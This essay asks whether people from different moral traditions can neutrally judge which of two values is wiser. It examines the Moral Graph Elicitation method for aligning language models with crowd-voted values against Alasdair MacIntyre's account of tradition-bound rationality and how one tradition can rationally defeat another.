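# Can people from different moral traditions judge neutrally which of two values is wiser?

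## How a crowd is asked which of two values is wiser

People from different moral traditions often disagree about which of two values is wiser to live by. Someone raised in a Confucian household may think that discipline comes first with a child, while someone raised in a liberal household may think that curiosity does. Both can give reasons, but both were also taught what a good reason looks like, so it is not obvious that either can judge between the two values without just applying their own tradition. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre argued that nobody can step outside every tradition to judge neutrally. He developed the argument in *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988) and *Three Rival Versions of Moral Enquiry* (1990). According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alasdair Chalmers MacIntyre*, both books examine the part traditions play in judgments about truth and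 falsity.

In 2023, a small group of researchers began asking people to vote on which of two values is wiser. They wanted to settle which values a language model such as ChatGPT should follow when it advises people, and they did not think a company's staff could settle this alone. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) describes the resulting method, Moral Graph Elicitation, and a trial of it with 500 Americans. A chatbot interviews people about their values, and the same people then vote on which values are wiser than others. Their votes produce a moral graph, a network of values in which an arrow from one value to another means that voters judged the second wiser in a stated context. A developer could later train a model to follow the values judged wisest. If MacIntyre is right, though, an arrow may reflect little more than the tradition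 that most of the voters share.

### From an opinion to a values card

Each participant in the trial started with one of three questions that a user might put to ChatGPT. In the first, a Christian girl is considering an abortion and asks what she should do. In the second, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old behave when he spends all his time at the computer and refuses to do his homework. In the third, a user asks what weapons the rioters of January 6, 2021 used. The participant then said what ChatGPT should consider in its reply.

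Most people answer with a rule, a goal or a slogan, but the method requires something narrower. Its first definition, taken from the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor, is that values are "criteria, used in choice, which are not merely instrumental". Klingefjord and colleagues give the example of choosing a restaurant where you can reconnect with a dear friend. You look for a place that is open and that allows the kind of intimacy you care about. Both are criteria, but only the second counts as a value, because it concerns something you want to honour or cherish.

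The interviewer (GPT-4, working from written instructions) can ask several types of questions to get from a slogan to a criterion of this kind. It can ask what the participant pays attention to when making similar choices, or what good thing a rule is meant to protect. If those questions don't work, it can ask for a story from the participant's life, or ask about someone the participant admires and what that person would notice. It then checks that the participant values the things mentioned for their own sake, not just as means to something else.

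The interview ends with a values card, which has a title, a one-line summary and a short list of things a person attends to when choosing. Participants can edit the card until they are satisfied with it. Two cards from the parenting question are the example from here on. "Inspiring Discipline" lists examples of discipline that can inspire the user, role models who embody it, strategies for instilling it, and the sense of achievement from disciplined action. "Igniting Curiosity" lists moments when the user's eyes light up with interest, signs of genuine curiosity, and opportunities to guide the user towards their passions.

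The list is there because people can use the same word for different values. Two people may both say they value honesty, while one attends to the strength of the evidence behind a claim and the other to whether the words match an inner sense of self. Under this method, they hold different values and get different cards. The format also excludes some answers. *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning*, a design document published in August 2023 by the Meaning Alignment Institute, the group behind the method, gives "white supremacy" as an example of something that is not a value under its definition. The interviewer instead looks for an underlying motive that others could relate to, such as protecting one's community.

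Software then merges duplicate cards. It compares the list on each new card with the lists on cards already in the pool, and when one looks close, a language model judges whether the two cards describe the same value. They count as the same only if someone following one list would notice exactly the same things as someone following the other, each author would feel that the other's card fully captured what they cared about, the cards are about equally detailed, and both authors would put any remaining difference down to oversight. If the cards match, the participant sees the older card and says how well it fits. Only cards from the merged pool go to the vote.

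A card has no separate line for why a person attends to these things. A Catholic and a Buddhist who notice the same things in a grieving friend could share a card, even if their beliefs about grief differ. This makes agreement easier to find, but it also removes part of what distinguishes their traditions before anyone votes.

### What raters are supposed to mean by "wiser"

By the paper's own definition, a person considers value A wiser than value B in a given context if, once they have learned to choose by A, they no longer need to choose by B in that context. This might be because A clarified what was really important about B, or because A balanced B adequately with other important values. The first reason comes from Taylor, and the second from Ruth Chang, a philosopher who writes about how people weigh unlike considerations.

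The definition compares two values only in one context. Curiosity might replace discipline when a child lacks motivation, while discipline might still be the value to choose by when a child keeps running into the road. The comparison also depends on whether the person who makes the change finds, after learning to live by A, that they can do without B.

Some changes of value fail the test, and Klingefjord and colleagues call these shifts in focus. For the parenting question, participants put forward values about discipline, curiosity and fostering a healthy family environment. The researchers treat the move from discipline to curiosity as a gain in wisdom, because both serve the same underlying good, for instance a sense of achievement, and curiosity serves it more effectively. A parent who moves from curiosity to a healthy family environment has decided that some other good matters, rather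 than finding a better way to serve the first. Neither value is wiser, so the graph should have no arrow between them.

Which value seems wiser depends on what people think the two values are for. If discipline serves achievement, curiosity can serve it too, perhaps better. But a parent who sees discipline as respect owed to elders would not describe it that way, and would see a move from discipline to curiosity as a shift in focus or simply a loss.

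### The transition story and the vote

Raters read a transition story rather than applying this definition by themselves. GPT-4 writes the story, a short first-person account of someone who used to choose by one value and now chooses by another. The model first groups cards that could plausibly be more and less wise versions of each other, then works through three questions about a pair.

The first is what both values were really about. For discipline and curiosity, the model answered that the narrator had wanted to instil discipline to foster a sense of achievement and personal growth. The discipline card already mentioned the sense of achievement, but neither card mentioned personal growth.

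The second question is what has become clear about the old value. The answer was that curiosity can drive growth and achievement more powerfully than discipline alone.

The third is how each item on the old card carries over to the new one. The model wrote that inspiring examples can be found among curious people as well as disciplined ones. It replaced strategies for instilling discipline with guiding someone towards their passions. It kept the sense of achievement, which it described as even more fulfilling when it comes from following one's curiosity.

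The model used these answers to write the story that raters saw. The narrator once believed that discipline was the key to success and pushed through routines, but felt exhausted and uninspired. Then a casual talk with a friend about astronomy led to hours of happy research that the narrator didn't have to force. The narrator concludes that curiosity can lead to growth in a more enjoyable and sustainable way. The context attached to the pair was "When motivation is an issue". No child appears in the story, although the original question was about a ten-year-old and his homework.

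Each rater reads three such stories, which the software picks because they are close to the rater's own card. The rater sees the two values cards next to each story and judges whether the person in it became wiser. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, an October 2023 report on the same trial, stresses that nobody asks raters which value they like more. The hope is that a rater who would not choose curiosity can still see that the narrator learned something.

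The vote does not quite match the definition. The definition concerns a person who has learned to choose by the new value and finds the old one unnecessary, while the rater judges an invented stranger from a story written to make the change look like a plausible gain. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the design cannot guarantee that raters mean by "wiser" what the paper means, but they think it makes this more likely.

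### From votes to a ranking

According to the 2024 paper, raters are asked whether the second value is wiser in a given context. They can answer yes, no or not sure, and an arrow goes into the graph if a majority says yes. The October 2023 report describes a stricter rule. Raters could call the change an increase in wisdom, a decrease, or a move to an unrelated or parallel concern, or say they were unsure. The researchers kept an arrow only if the answers clustered together, and discarded it if a substantial minority thought it should point the other way.

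The two descriptions differ in ways that matter for a mixed crowd. Suppose sixty of a hundred raters share one tradition, forty share another, and each group votes as a block. A bare majority rule would give the sixty their arrow, while the stricter rule would produce no arrow, so the graph would not show either value as wiser. The longer list of answers also lets raters report a shift in focus. If the only options are yes, no and not sure, a rater who thinks the narrator has merely started to care about something else has to answer "no" or "not sure".

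In the last step, the researchers turn the arrows into a ranking with PageRank, the algorithm Google's founders devised to rank web pages by the links between them. Each card passes a share of its score along its outgoing arrows, so a card scores well when high-scoring cards point to it. If one arrow runs from card B to card A and another from A to card D, counting incoming arrows would tie A and D at one each. PageRank puts D first because its arrow comes from A, which has an incoming arrow of its own, while B has none.

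The August 2023 design document uses three imaginary participants to justify counting a vote for one value as support for another. Alice thinks that Betty's value is wiser than her own, and Betty thinks the same of Carla's. It may then be reasonable to count Alice as backing Carla's value too, because Alice has in effect said that Betty is wise about this matter. This seems fair among people with a common outlook. But if Betty and Carla share a tradition that Alice does not, Alice might well accept that Betty's value is wiser than her own and deny that Carla's is wiser still. Her vote would then count towards a value she does not back. The document says that it assumes some transitivity here, and that this needs more research.

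### What "neutral" could mean here

So far "tradition" has loosely meant an upbringing. MacIntyre uses the word more exactly. In a passage from *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* that Washofsky quotes in *Re-examining progressive halakhah*, he calls a tradition "an argument extended through time". Over generations, members of a community with its own texts, practices and standards argue about what is good and how to reason about it. They keep redefining their basic agreements, partly by answering outside critics and partly by debating among themselves what those agreements mean. They can disagree about a lot, but they inherit, among other things, a form of practical rationality, meaning a way of reasoning about what to do, together with standards for telling good reasons for action from bad ones.

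Whether raters can judge neutrally between traditions depends on what one asks of neutrality, and the word has at least three senses.

The most ambitious kind of neutrality relies on a standard that belongs to no tradition. Two bakers from rival schools who disagree about which loaf is heavier can weigh both on a balance, and the result doesn't depend on either school. Judging values this neutrally would require a similarly independent way to measure wisdom.

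A standard is shared when each tradition concerned can accept it on its own grounds. A Muslim family and a strict Methodist family planning a wedding may agree, each for its own religious reasons, that a good reception serves no alcohol. Their standard still depends on their two traditions, and a third family that toasts the couple with champagne may reject it.

An even-handed procedure treats members of all traditions alike, wherever the procedure itself came from. For example, the residents of a block of flats might vote on what colour to paint the stairwell, with one vote per household. This treats every household the same, but the result still reflects what most of them like. If most of them come from the same town, the winning colour may well be that town's favourite.

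Klingefjord and colleagues write that their definition of wisdom lets them approach morality without a final justification such as Kant's categorical imperative or a rule to maximise pleasure. They describe moral learning as a step from one set of values to another that is justified locally, "without referencing an ultimate grounding or universal rule". They claim that people can recognise a particular step as an improvement without first having a standard that stands outside all traditions, but they do not claim to have such a standard themselves. This leaves open whether one exists.

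The group still needs some neutrality, because its October 2023 report sets the goal of a single model that people all around the world can consider wise. Using the same interview and voting screens for everyone helps make the procedure even-handed, but raters from one tradition would also have to make judgments that people in another could accept for reasons of their own, which is a shared standard. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar promise for a wider family of methods that includes this one. It says these methods should work like a grammar, constraining the form a value takes while leaving open which values a person or community endorses. It also says that whether a change is an improvement should be judged from the perspective of the person who holds the value or of the moral community.

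Those two perspectives can differ when the person belongs to one community and the raters to another. The trial provides little evidence about that case because its participants, though balanced by age, sex and political affiliation, were all in the United States. Klingefjord and colleagues name Nigeria, China and the United Arab Emirates as examples of places where the method might work differently. Edelman and colleagues still list as an open question whether the method can capture collective values across larger and more diverse populations.

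## MacIntyre's claim that standards of practical reasoning belong to traditions

Klingefjord and colleagues leave open whether an independent standard exists, but the Scottish philosopher MacIntyre (1929–2025) denied that one does. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he began as a Marxist and from 1984 called himself a Thomist, a follower of the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas. His case against neutral standards begins in *After Virtue* (1981), where he asks why moral arguments in modern societies so rarely end.

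### Why moral arguments do not end

One of MacIntyre's examples is abortion, which one of the trial's questions was also about. According to *Alasdair MacIntyre's Tradition-Constituted Inquiry*, a chapter of *The Limits of Liberalism*, he presents three arguments. The first is that people have rights over their own bodies, so a woman may have an abortion. The second is that a woman who cannot will that her own mother had aborted her can't deny others the right to life she claims for herself. The third is that taking an innocent human life is murder, and abortion does this, so it is wrong.

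Each conclusion follows from its premises, so none of the three people can fault the others' logic. They start from different premises, and they have no agreed way to weigh a right over one's body against a ban on killing. MacIntyre finds the same pattern in arguments about economic justice. People who start from equal opportunity may want to abolish private schools, while people who start from the freedom to make any agreement that hurts nobody else want the state to leave those schools alone. He calls such arguments incommensurable, meaning that the two sides have no common scale. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn used the same term for rival scientific theories.

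MacIntyre thinks this explains why public moral argument is so shrill. When people can't offer a reason the other side must accept, pressure is about all they have left. It also explains why people often talk as if emotivism were true, that is, as if a moral judgment only expressed the speaker's preferences or feelings.

To explain how things got this way, MacIntyre imagines a society that destroys its science and later tries to revive it from torn and charred pages. People recite the surviving theories and argue about them, but they have lost the background that gave the words their sense. He thinks modern moral language is in a similar state, with fragments that come from more than one source. The philosopher Bernard Williams compared them to the ruins of more than one building when he reviewed MacIntyre's next book for the London Review of Books.

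In older European moral thought, "ought" rested on God's law and on a view of what a human life is for. If you know what a watch is, you also know what it ought to do, and Aristotle thought something similar about people. Early modern philosophers gave up this idea of a human purpose but kept much of the morality. Hume tried to justify that morality by the passions, Kant by reason and Kierkegaard by choice, and MacIntyre thinks all three failed.

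MacIntyre's description of moral arguments is easier to accept than his history of them. Rondel (2024), in *After Virtue's Critique of Liberalism*, admires MacIntyre's book but doubts that anyone can trace the state of a whole culture to a few philosophical ideas from the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. Endless disagreement is also weak evidence that no common standard exists. Doctors disagreed for centuries about what caused cholera, even though there was a right answer. MacIntyre therefore needs a further argument, about how people come to have standards of reasoning.

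### How people learn what a good reason is

*After Virtue* already contains part of that argument, in a story about chess. An adult wants to teach the game to a child who cares only about candy, so the adult gives the child candy, first for playing and then for winning. As long as the child plays only for candy, the child has no reason not to cheat when nobody is looking. But if the child comes to care about the skill and imagination that chess calls for, cheating defeats the purpose of playing.

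MacIntyre uses the story to explain the virtues, but it also bears on reasons. At the start, the child couldn't have judged which of two moves was finer, or seen why that mattered. The child first had to accept a teacher's authority, and the teacher's standards came from generations of players who had improved on one another's play.

In *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* MacIntyre says much the same about reasoning in general. People learn from a community which considerations count, and even the community's first principles have to be justified by the history of its arguments. In a passage quoted in *Alasdair MacIntyre's Critique of Liberalism* (Gorelangton, 2019), he writes that these principles are justified by their superiority to all earlier attempts within the same tradition. They do not have to be acceptable to every rational person. He concludes that there are "rationalities rather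 than rationality" (quoted in *Narrative and the Rationality of Traditions*, Lutz, 2019).

That people learn their standards inside a tradition doesn't show that the standards hold only there. Children learn arithmetic at a particular school in a particular language, and it is still true elsewhere. MacIntyre also has to show that traditions teach different things about what counts as a reason, and he spends most of his 1988 book trying to do so.

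### One decision, four kinds of reason

Suppose the parent in the trial's second question decides to lock the computer away until the boy has done his homework. Every account of practical reasoning that MacIntyre compares could support this decision, but they differ over what would make it reasonable and whether the boy's wish to keep playing counts against it.

On MacIntyre's reading of Aristotle, the parent reasons as a citizen. To reason well, the parent starts from what is good for this boy as someone who will share in the life of a city, and then works out what the situation calls for. A boy who never learns to finish a dull task will make a poor friend and a poor juror, so the parent locks the computer in a cupboard. The parent can learn from the boy's wish to play how much training his desires still need, but the wish is not itself a reason to let him play. The act of locking the computer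 away is the conclusion of this reasoning. A parent who agrees with every step and then does nothing has failed as a reasoner, or has a character that gets in the way of reasoning.

Augustine, the North African bishop whose writings shaped Western Christianity, thought that people can see what is good and still will something else. He remembered stealing pears in his youth when he had better ones at home. He thought it mattered most whether the will is turned towards God, and that it cannot turn itself without God's help. Aquinas later fitted Aristotle's reasoning about virtue into this framework. A parent who reasons as Aquinas did would still ask which habits the boy needs, but would direct those habits towards a final end beyond the city. The parent would also have to examine their own will, because locking up the computer out of wounded pride would be a fault even if the boy did his homework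 and was better for it.

Hume denied that reason can move anyone to act. The parent can use reason to learn that the homework is due tomorrow and that the lock works, but only a passion, such as worry or love, supplies a motive. Passions vary with mood and with how close we are to someone, and the parent may be furious at nine o'clock and tender at ten. People correct for this by asking how the conduct would strike someone outside the quarrel, a viewpoint they can share with others. The boy's wish has some weight here, because a sympathetic observer would feel it too. MacIntyre adds that this shared viewpoint belonged to a particular society. *MacIntyre, Whose Justice?* (Quinn, 1991), a review of the book, explains that MacIntyre read Hume as expressing in philosophy the principles of the dominant English social order of his time, in which people arranged their passions and interests for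 mutual satisfaction.

In modern liberal reasoning, as MacIntyre describes it, the parent reasons simply as an individual. The parent wants good marks, a quiet evening and the boy's affection, ranks these wants, and picks the action that best satisfies the ranking. "I want him to do well" is a reason without any theory of what a boy is for. The boy's "I want to play" is the same kind of reason, so the two would naturally bargain. The parent might offer an hour at the computer in exchange for an hour of homework.

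A parent who learned to reason from Aristotle and one who learned from modern liberalism could therefore both lock up the computer and still disagree about whether the boy had given them any reason not to. They would disagree about what counts as a reason, before weighing one reason against another.

Hume holds that reason serves the passions, while Aristotle and Aquinas hold that it can direct them. Looking at more cases of how people behave wouldn't do much to settle this either. Suppose a man stops drinking because he has thought about the harm to his liver. Aristotle could say that reason directed his desire, and Hume could say that a calm desire for health overcame a livelier one for wine. MacIntyre argues that nobody can describe such examples without already using some theory of action, which Quinn compares to Kuhn's view of scientific observation.

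Quinn rejects much of the book but thinks its histories illustrate this kind of diversity well. But the histories are about philosophers, whom MacIntyre chose partly because they disagree. Parents in ancient Athens and eighteenth-century Edinburgh may have agreed about more than Aristotle and Hume did. Comparing Aristotle with Hume shows that people can disagree about what a reason is, but it doesn't show how often ordinary people do.

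### The two theses

MacIntyre concludes from these histories that people put forward, defend and criticise accounts of justice and practical rationality only "from within some one particular tradition" (quoted in Lutz), as they talk, cooperate and quarrel with others who share it. In his view, a person who calls a reason good or bad is always using the standards of some tradition.

A few pages later, MacIntyre argues that there is no neutral ground outside all traditions with rational resources sufficient for enquiry. Anyone who claims to stand there, he says, is either mistaken or has adopted the standpoint of a tradition without admitting it. Together, the two theses make up what he calls tradition-constituted rationality.

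MacIntyre grants that all the traditions he studies respect logic, since otherwise their members couldn't contradict one another. Logic rules out the parent believing both that the boy needs discipline and that he doesn't, but it doesn't settle whether a child's wish is a reason. On his view, the traditions do share some standards, but these aren't sufficient to settle their disputes.

A person could accept the thesis about justification as a fair summary of history and still hope that someone will one day find neutral ground. MacIntyre replies that a person outside every tradition would have no standards with which to look for it. Quinn points out, though, that a judge can be outside both traditions in a dispute without being outside all traditions. His example is a natural scientist who compares rival moral traditions. A Buddhist who votes on a dispute between a Confucian and a liberal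 would also be such a judge. Having no stake in either side has some value, but the judge still brings standards that both sides might reject.

If MacIntyre's theses are true, no standard is independent of all traditions, though different traditions could still share one. MacIntyre also believed that one tradition can defeat another by the defeated tradition's own standards. Critics have asked whether he can assert the theses as true for everybody without refuting himself.

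### Liberalism as one more tradition

Many people would say that liberal societies found neutral ground long ago, because the state doesn't tell citizens how to live, and Catholics, Muslims and atheists can each pursue their own idea of a good life under the same laws. "Liberal" in this sense describes most conservatives as well as most people Americans call liberals.

MacIntyre argues in a chapter of the 1988 book that this is a mistake. Liberalism began, he writes, as an appeal to principles that any rational person could share, against what its founders felt to be the tyranny of tradition. But liberals never agreed on what the principles were. Early liberals saw this as a grave defect to fix as soon as possible. In passages that Rondel quotes, MacIntyre argues that their successors came to treat the endless debate as a kind of virtue and cared less and less about reaching a conclusion.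 By then liberalism had become what MacIntyre means by a tradition, an argument that runs through generations and is embodied in institutions. He thinks it also has an overriding good, the survival of the liberal order itself.

MacIntyre's account of how a liberal society reaches decisions is his argument that bears most directly on votes about values. In his account, people bring convictions about what is good to public debate, but the debate can only record these convictions as preferences, not settle which are true. Elections, markets and opinion surveys then tally the preferences, and in a market the tally depends on what each person can pay. Citizens also argue about whether the rules for tallying are just, and when they cannot agree the courts decide, which is why MacIntyre calls lawyers rather than philosophers "the clergy of liberalism".

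A town might vote on whether to hold school football on Sundays. One mother votes no because Sunday belongs to God, and another because she works on Sundays and can't drive her son to the pitch. Giving them one vote each is fair in an obvious way, but the first mother did not think she was reporting a preference. The count leaves out her reason, though nobody has refuted it. A procedure can therefore treat people equally and still rest on a view about their reasons, in this case that they are preferences.

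Moral Graph Elicitation isn't a plain tally of preferences, but it does count every "yes" the same, whatever the rater's grounds for it were.

Quinn objects that MacIntyre misidentifies liberalism's overriding good. Liberals care about individuals, Quinn argues, so they can't think that a social and political order matters more than everything else in all circumstances. This objection seems right for many liberals, but it damages only part of MacIntyre's argument, since liberalism could be a tradition with some other highest good, such as autonomy.

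Liberal philosophers also have a more careful definition of neutrality. As Rondel explains, many now accept that laws favour some ways of life in practice, and ask only that the state not justify a law by claiming that one way of life is better than another. On Rondel's account, MacIntyre thinks that drawing ever finer distinctions like this one is just what the liberal tradition does. He may well be right, but where a distinction comes from doesn't settle whether it works. It is a further question whether people from different traditions could each accept a political order for their own reasons, as the American philosopher John Rawls hoped.

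MacIntyre wanted the state to keep up the appearance of neutrality. In a later essay that Rondel quotes, he calls it "an important fiction" and sides with liberals in defending a range of civil liberties. He seems to have thought that an even-handed procedure can be worth having without being neutral between conceptions of the good.

### People who hold fragments of several traditions

MacIntyre's last chapter casts doubt on the assumption, made so far, that each rater has a tradition of their own. He thinks most people in modern societies don't fully belong to any one tradition but aren't outside all of them either. They accept liberal assumptions in public life, usually without noticing, and in other parts of their lives draw on whatever they have picked up from family, church and school. They have many half-convictions and few settled ones, and seldom get the chance to examine how these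 fit together.

In one day, a father might tell his son that a promise is a promise, bargain with him over computer time, and pray with him for patience. If this father votes on whether curiosity is wiser than discipline, it isn't clear which standards he will use, and he may not know himself. Having several standards doesn't make him neutral, because they don't fit together and he has no independent standard for choosing between them. If MacIntyre is right that people fall back on liberal assumptions in public, an online vote among strangers may bring out those assumptions more than the ones he relies on when he prays with his son.

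MacIntyre treats traditions as the units for talking about rationality, but it is doubtful that they are the right ones if people mix traditions so freely and the members of each disagree so much among themselves. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, reviewing his book for The New York Review of Books, noted that people argue over the laws even within a single society.

MacIntyre can answer much of this. He defines a tradition as an argument, so we should expect disagreement within it. His histories also include a lot of mixing between traditions. Aquinas joined Aristotle's philosophy to Augustine's theology when the two were in open conflict, and the Scottish tradition, which Lutz lists among MacIntyre's main cases, blended Calvinist Augustinianism with Renaissance Aristotelianism. In his review of *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?*, the philosopher Richard Bernstein stressed that traditions,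 as MacIntyre describes them, are not isolated from one another.

If two traditions can become one, however, MacIntyre needs to say when they have done so. His best reply is probably that people belong to the same tradition when they share enough standards to agree on what would count as progress in their arguments. But "enough" is a matter of degree. Aquinas and his students clearly shared enough, while a random sample of Americans might share enough to argue about homework but not about abortion.

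The claim that people always reason from within "some one particular tradition" then looks too strong for the father in the example. A weaker claim still holds, that anyone who judges between two values uses standards that they learned somewhere and that have a history. This is enough to cast doubt on an independent standard if, as MacIntyre argues, people learned different things about what a reason is through those histories. But it doesn't give us reason to expect raters from the same tradition to agree, with every Catholic judging one way and every liberal another.

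Mixed inheritances may also produce real agreement. Comment's *Reason Community and the Common Good* describes an objection from Jeffrey Stout, a philosopher of religion who thinks modern societies share more practical reasoning than MacIntyre admits. After the wars of religion, people in the West decided to limit what politics is for, so that they could disagree in peace and pursue different goods. MacIntyre would reply that this agreement is just the liberal tradition again. But many Catholics, Calvinists and Jews now accept it for their own reasons, which makes it theirs even if it is also liberal.

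## How one tradition can defeat another, on MacIntyre's account

If every standard of reasoning belongs to some tradition, reason may seem unable to settle a dispute between two traditions, because each side can justify its view by its own standards and there are no others to appeal to. MacIntyre knew that his theses invite this relativist conclusion. *Alasdair MacIntyre's Tradition-Constituted Inquiry* quotes his own statement of the challenge, that every tradition would have "as much and as little claim to our allegiance as any other".

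MacIntyre thinks people can recognize that a rival tradition is better than their own without a neutral standard. They can discover that their tradition fails by its own standards and that the rival succeeds where theirs failed. He thinks relativists and the Enlightenment thinkers they reject both wrongly assume that only a neutral standard could show one tradition to be better than another. He first worked out his account for individuals, in the 1977 essay *Epistemological Crises, Dramatic Narrative, and the Philosophy of Science*, which he republished in 2006.

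### A crisis and the story that ends it

MacIntyre begins with examples from ordinary life. A man believes his employers value him highly, and they suddenly fire him. Someone falls out of love and can't understand how he could have been so wrong about the other person. The fired man had evidence for his belief, perhaps friendly greetings and good reviews. He now sees that it fitted another interpretation just as well, and he doesn't know how to interpret the next friendly greeting.

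A person is in what MacIntyre calls an epistemological crisis when their methods no longer solve problems that they recognise by their own standards. The same can happen to the members of a whole tradition.

A new belief isn't enough to end the crisis. The fired man may decide that his boss is a hypocrite, but he still has reason to distrust his own judgment, which has just failed him. As Lutz explains, he also needs a story that shows both how he could reasonably have believed what he did and how the belief misled him so badly. Perhaps the firm praised everyone while it was running out of money, and he saw only the praise. His old view then becomes part of a larger story.

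MacIntyre's literary example is Hamlet, who comes home to find his father dead and his mother married to his uncle. Hamlet has too many ways to understand this. He could see himself as an avenger in a Norse saga, as a Renaissance courtier, or as a player in a struggle for power. Each would determine what he counts as evidence, so he can't use the evidence to choose between them. He got these ways of understanding from his culture, and the blog essay *Epistemological Crises and Dramatic Narrative* (2006) quotes MacIntyre calling Hamlet's trouble "a crisis in the tradition that has formed the self".

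Jane Austen's Emma misjudges the social position of her friend Harriet, discovers her mistake, and adopts the view of the sensible Mr Knightley. The philosopher David Corfield notes in *More about MacIntyre* that nothing in the novel suggests this new view might also turn out to be wrong. MacIntyre thinks that someone who has been through a crisis should learn, as Emma does not, that the new account may also fail one day, and so may the standards by which it now looks better. On his view, people can claim at most that it is the best account so far.

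MacIntyre complains that philosophers have usually been Emmas rather than Hamlets. Descartes should have been a Hamlet, since he set out to doubt everything he had learned, but he ended up certain. MacIntyre doubts that Descartes ever carried out this plan. Someone who really believed that they knew nothing wouldn't know how to begin, and Descartes went on trusting his French and Latin. His "I think, therefore I am" also has a forerunner in Augustine. On this view, people have to repair their beliefs with what they have inherited, because they have nothing else to work with.

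### Three stages and three conditions

In *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* MacIntyre describes three stages in the growth of a tradition. In the first, nobody questions its beliefs, texts and authorities. In the second, people notice that these are inadequate, perhaps because two texts conflict or because a new situation arises that none of them covers. In the third, members reformulate their beliefs to fix these inadequacies. They may reinterpret a text they hold sacred, but they won't reject it.

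In a hypothetical valley, families have always kept themselves safe through vengeance. A man who avenges his brother protects his surviving kin by making others afraid to harm them. Over time people notice that feuds outlast their causes, and that the old songs give different rules for when a feud may end. The tradition grows in an ordinary way when the elders respond with a new rule that lets a killer's family pay in cattle.

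Suppose the rule fails, though, and the feuds go on killing the sons whom vengeance was supposed to protect. The elders propose more rules, and each one leads to new quarrels. The people of the valley are now in an epistemological crisis. They can recognize the failure by their own standards, because they always said that the purpose of vengeance was to keep their families safe.

MacIntyre sets three conditions for resolving such a crisis:

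1. The members must solve the problem that caused it, usually with new or altered concepts.
2. They must explain why they could not solve it before.
3. They must do both in a way that keeps a basic continuity with the tradition as it was.

The valley might meet all three requirements with a council of elders who judge killings. The council solves the problem if fewer sons die. The elders can also explain the earlier failure. Each family judged its own case and felt its own losses more, so a repayment that seemed fair to one side seemed like a new offence to the other. And the council still has the same purpose as vengeance, which is to protect kin.

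The second condition makes this more than a change of fashion. If the feuds had died down after a good harvest, people would have been safer but would have learned nothing about vengeance.

### Why the losing side can see that it has lost

Suppose that the valley never thinks of a council, and that a town downriver has courts. In the town, a killing is an offence against everyone, and the victim's family has no special right to answer it. People from the valley who learn how the courts work find that the courts prevent feuds, and that the townspeople can explain why vengeance never could. The town's ideas meet the first two conditions but not the third, because nothing in the valley's songs or customs suggests that a brother's death is a matter for strangers.

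MacIntyre thinks that the people of the valley then have good reason to accept that the town's tradition is rationally superior to their own. By rational defeat, he means that one tradition proves superior to another by solving problems the other could not and explaining why it failed. The valley's people set the test themselves, because they had identified the problem and failed to solve it. Christian Early's *MacIntyre narrative rationality and faith* (2001) describes such a conversion as a move towards greater intelligibility rather than an irrational leap. MacIntyre thinks science changes in the same way, and uses Galileo's victory over Aristotelian physics as an example.

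This answers the relativist who says reason can never decide between traditions, but it doesn't show that reason always can. If the people of the valley valued vengeance for its own sake, they would grieve for their dead sons but accept the deaths as part of keeping their honour, and the town's courts would solve a problem they didn't have. A tradition is hard to defeat in this way if its people expect little of it. MacIntyre accepts part of this, since he says two traditions may remain opposed for a long time without either side able to show that it is superior.

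Another difficulty is that the townspeople will tell the story of the failure in their own terms, and may describe as a failure something that the people of the valley regard as a success. MacIntyre's account works only if the people of the valley can recognise their own history in the town's version. Whether the conditions are themselves a neutral standard is a separate question.

A series of such defeats also doesn't obviously lead towards the truth. People in the valley may judge by their own standards that the town's way of life is better, and people in the town may later judge the same of some third place, without anyone getting closer to how people really ought to live. MacIntyre believes there is a timeless truth and that enquiry aims at it. He can say that a view is more likely to be near that truth if it explains its rivals' failures as well as its own successes. That seems reasonable,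 but it is weaker than a proof, and he doesn't claim to have one.

### Aquinas between Augustine and Aristotle

MacIntyre's main moral example comes from thirteenth-century Paris, where theologians worked in a tradition that went back to Augustine. According to the Gifford Lectures website's summary of the lectures that became *Three Rival Versions of Moral Enquiry*, Augustinians held that rational enquiry begins with a commitment to Christian belief, and that people must learn from an authoritative tradition how to judge themselves. But scholars in Paris were also reading new Latin translations of Aristotle, who had explained a great deal about nature and human conduct without that commitment.

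Each tradition had a problem that its own members could recognise. The Augustinians believed that God made the world and that no truth could contradict another. Aristotle clearly knew things about nature that they didn't, but he also argued that the world had no beginning, which contradicts Genesis. If they banned his books, they would lose that knowledge, and if they taught them unchanged, they would have to accept the contradiction.

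The Aristotelians had trouble giving a consistent account of happiness. Aristotle said that the final end of human life must be complete and lack nothing, but he also admitted that great misfortune can spoil a good person's life, so no life he described quite fits his definition. He was also puzzled that people do what they know to be worse. He could explain it by passion, or by knowledge that a person has but isn't using, but neither explanation seems to cover Augustine's theft of the pears.

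Aquinas tried to solve these problems together, as MacIntyre's first condition requires. He argued that Aristotle had not proved that the world is eternal, and that reason alone can't prove that it had a beginning. Christians could therefore believe on faith that it had one and keep most of Aristotle's science. He held that complete happiness lies in the vision of God after death, and that the happiness Aristotle described is the partial kind people can have in this life. He drew on Augustine's account of the will to explain why people do what they know to be worse.

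To meet the second condition, he had to explain why the earlier thinkers got stuck. Aristotle could say what complete happiness must be like, but he looked for it in the only life he knew. Without Augustine's idea of a will that has gone wrong, he had to blame bad choices on ignorance, passion or poor training. The Augustinians understood how the soul depends on God, but they had a much less developed account of how natural things work through their own causes, so they were poorly equipped to separate what they could accept in Aristotle from what they had to reject.

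The third condition, continuity, is the easiest to see. Augustinians who read Aquinas still find that people need God's grace and that the love of God is the point of life, and Aristotelians still find the virtues described as habits and practical wisdom as the skill of applying them. Aquinas also continued both traditions' debates. In his *Summa Theologiae* he opens each question with objections, many of them drawn from earlier authorities, and then answers each one, so a reader with a better objection can see where it belongs.

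The example is impressive, but Aquinas's solution to the problem about happiness works only if there is a God and a life after death. An Aristotelian who believes in neither may agree that Aristotle left a gap but deny that Aquinas filled it. Aquinas argued for God's existence from premises about motion and causes that many Aristotelians accepted, so whether the synthesis succeeds depends partly on those arguments.

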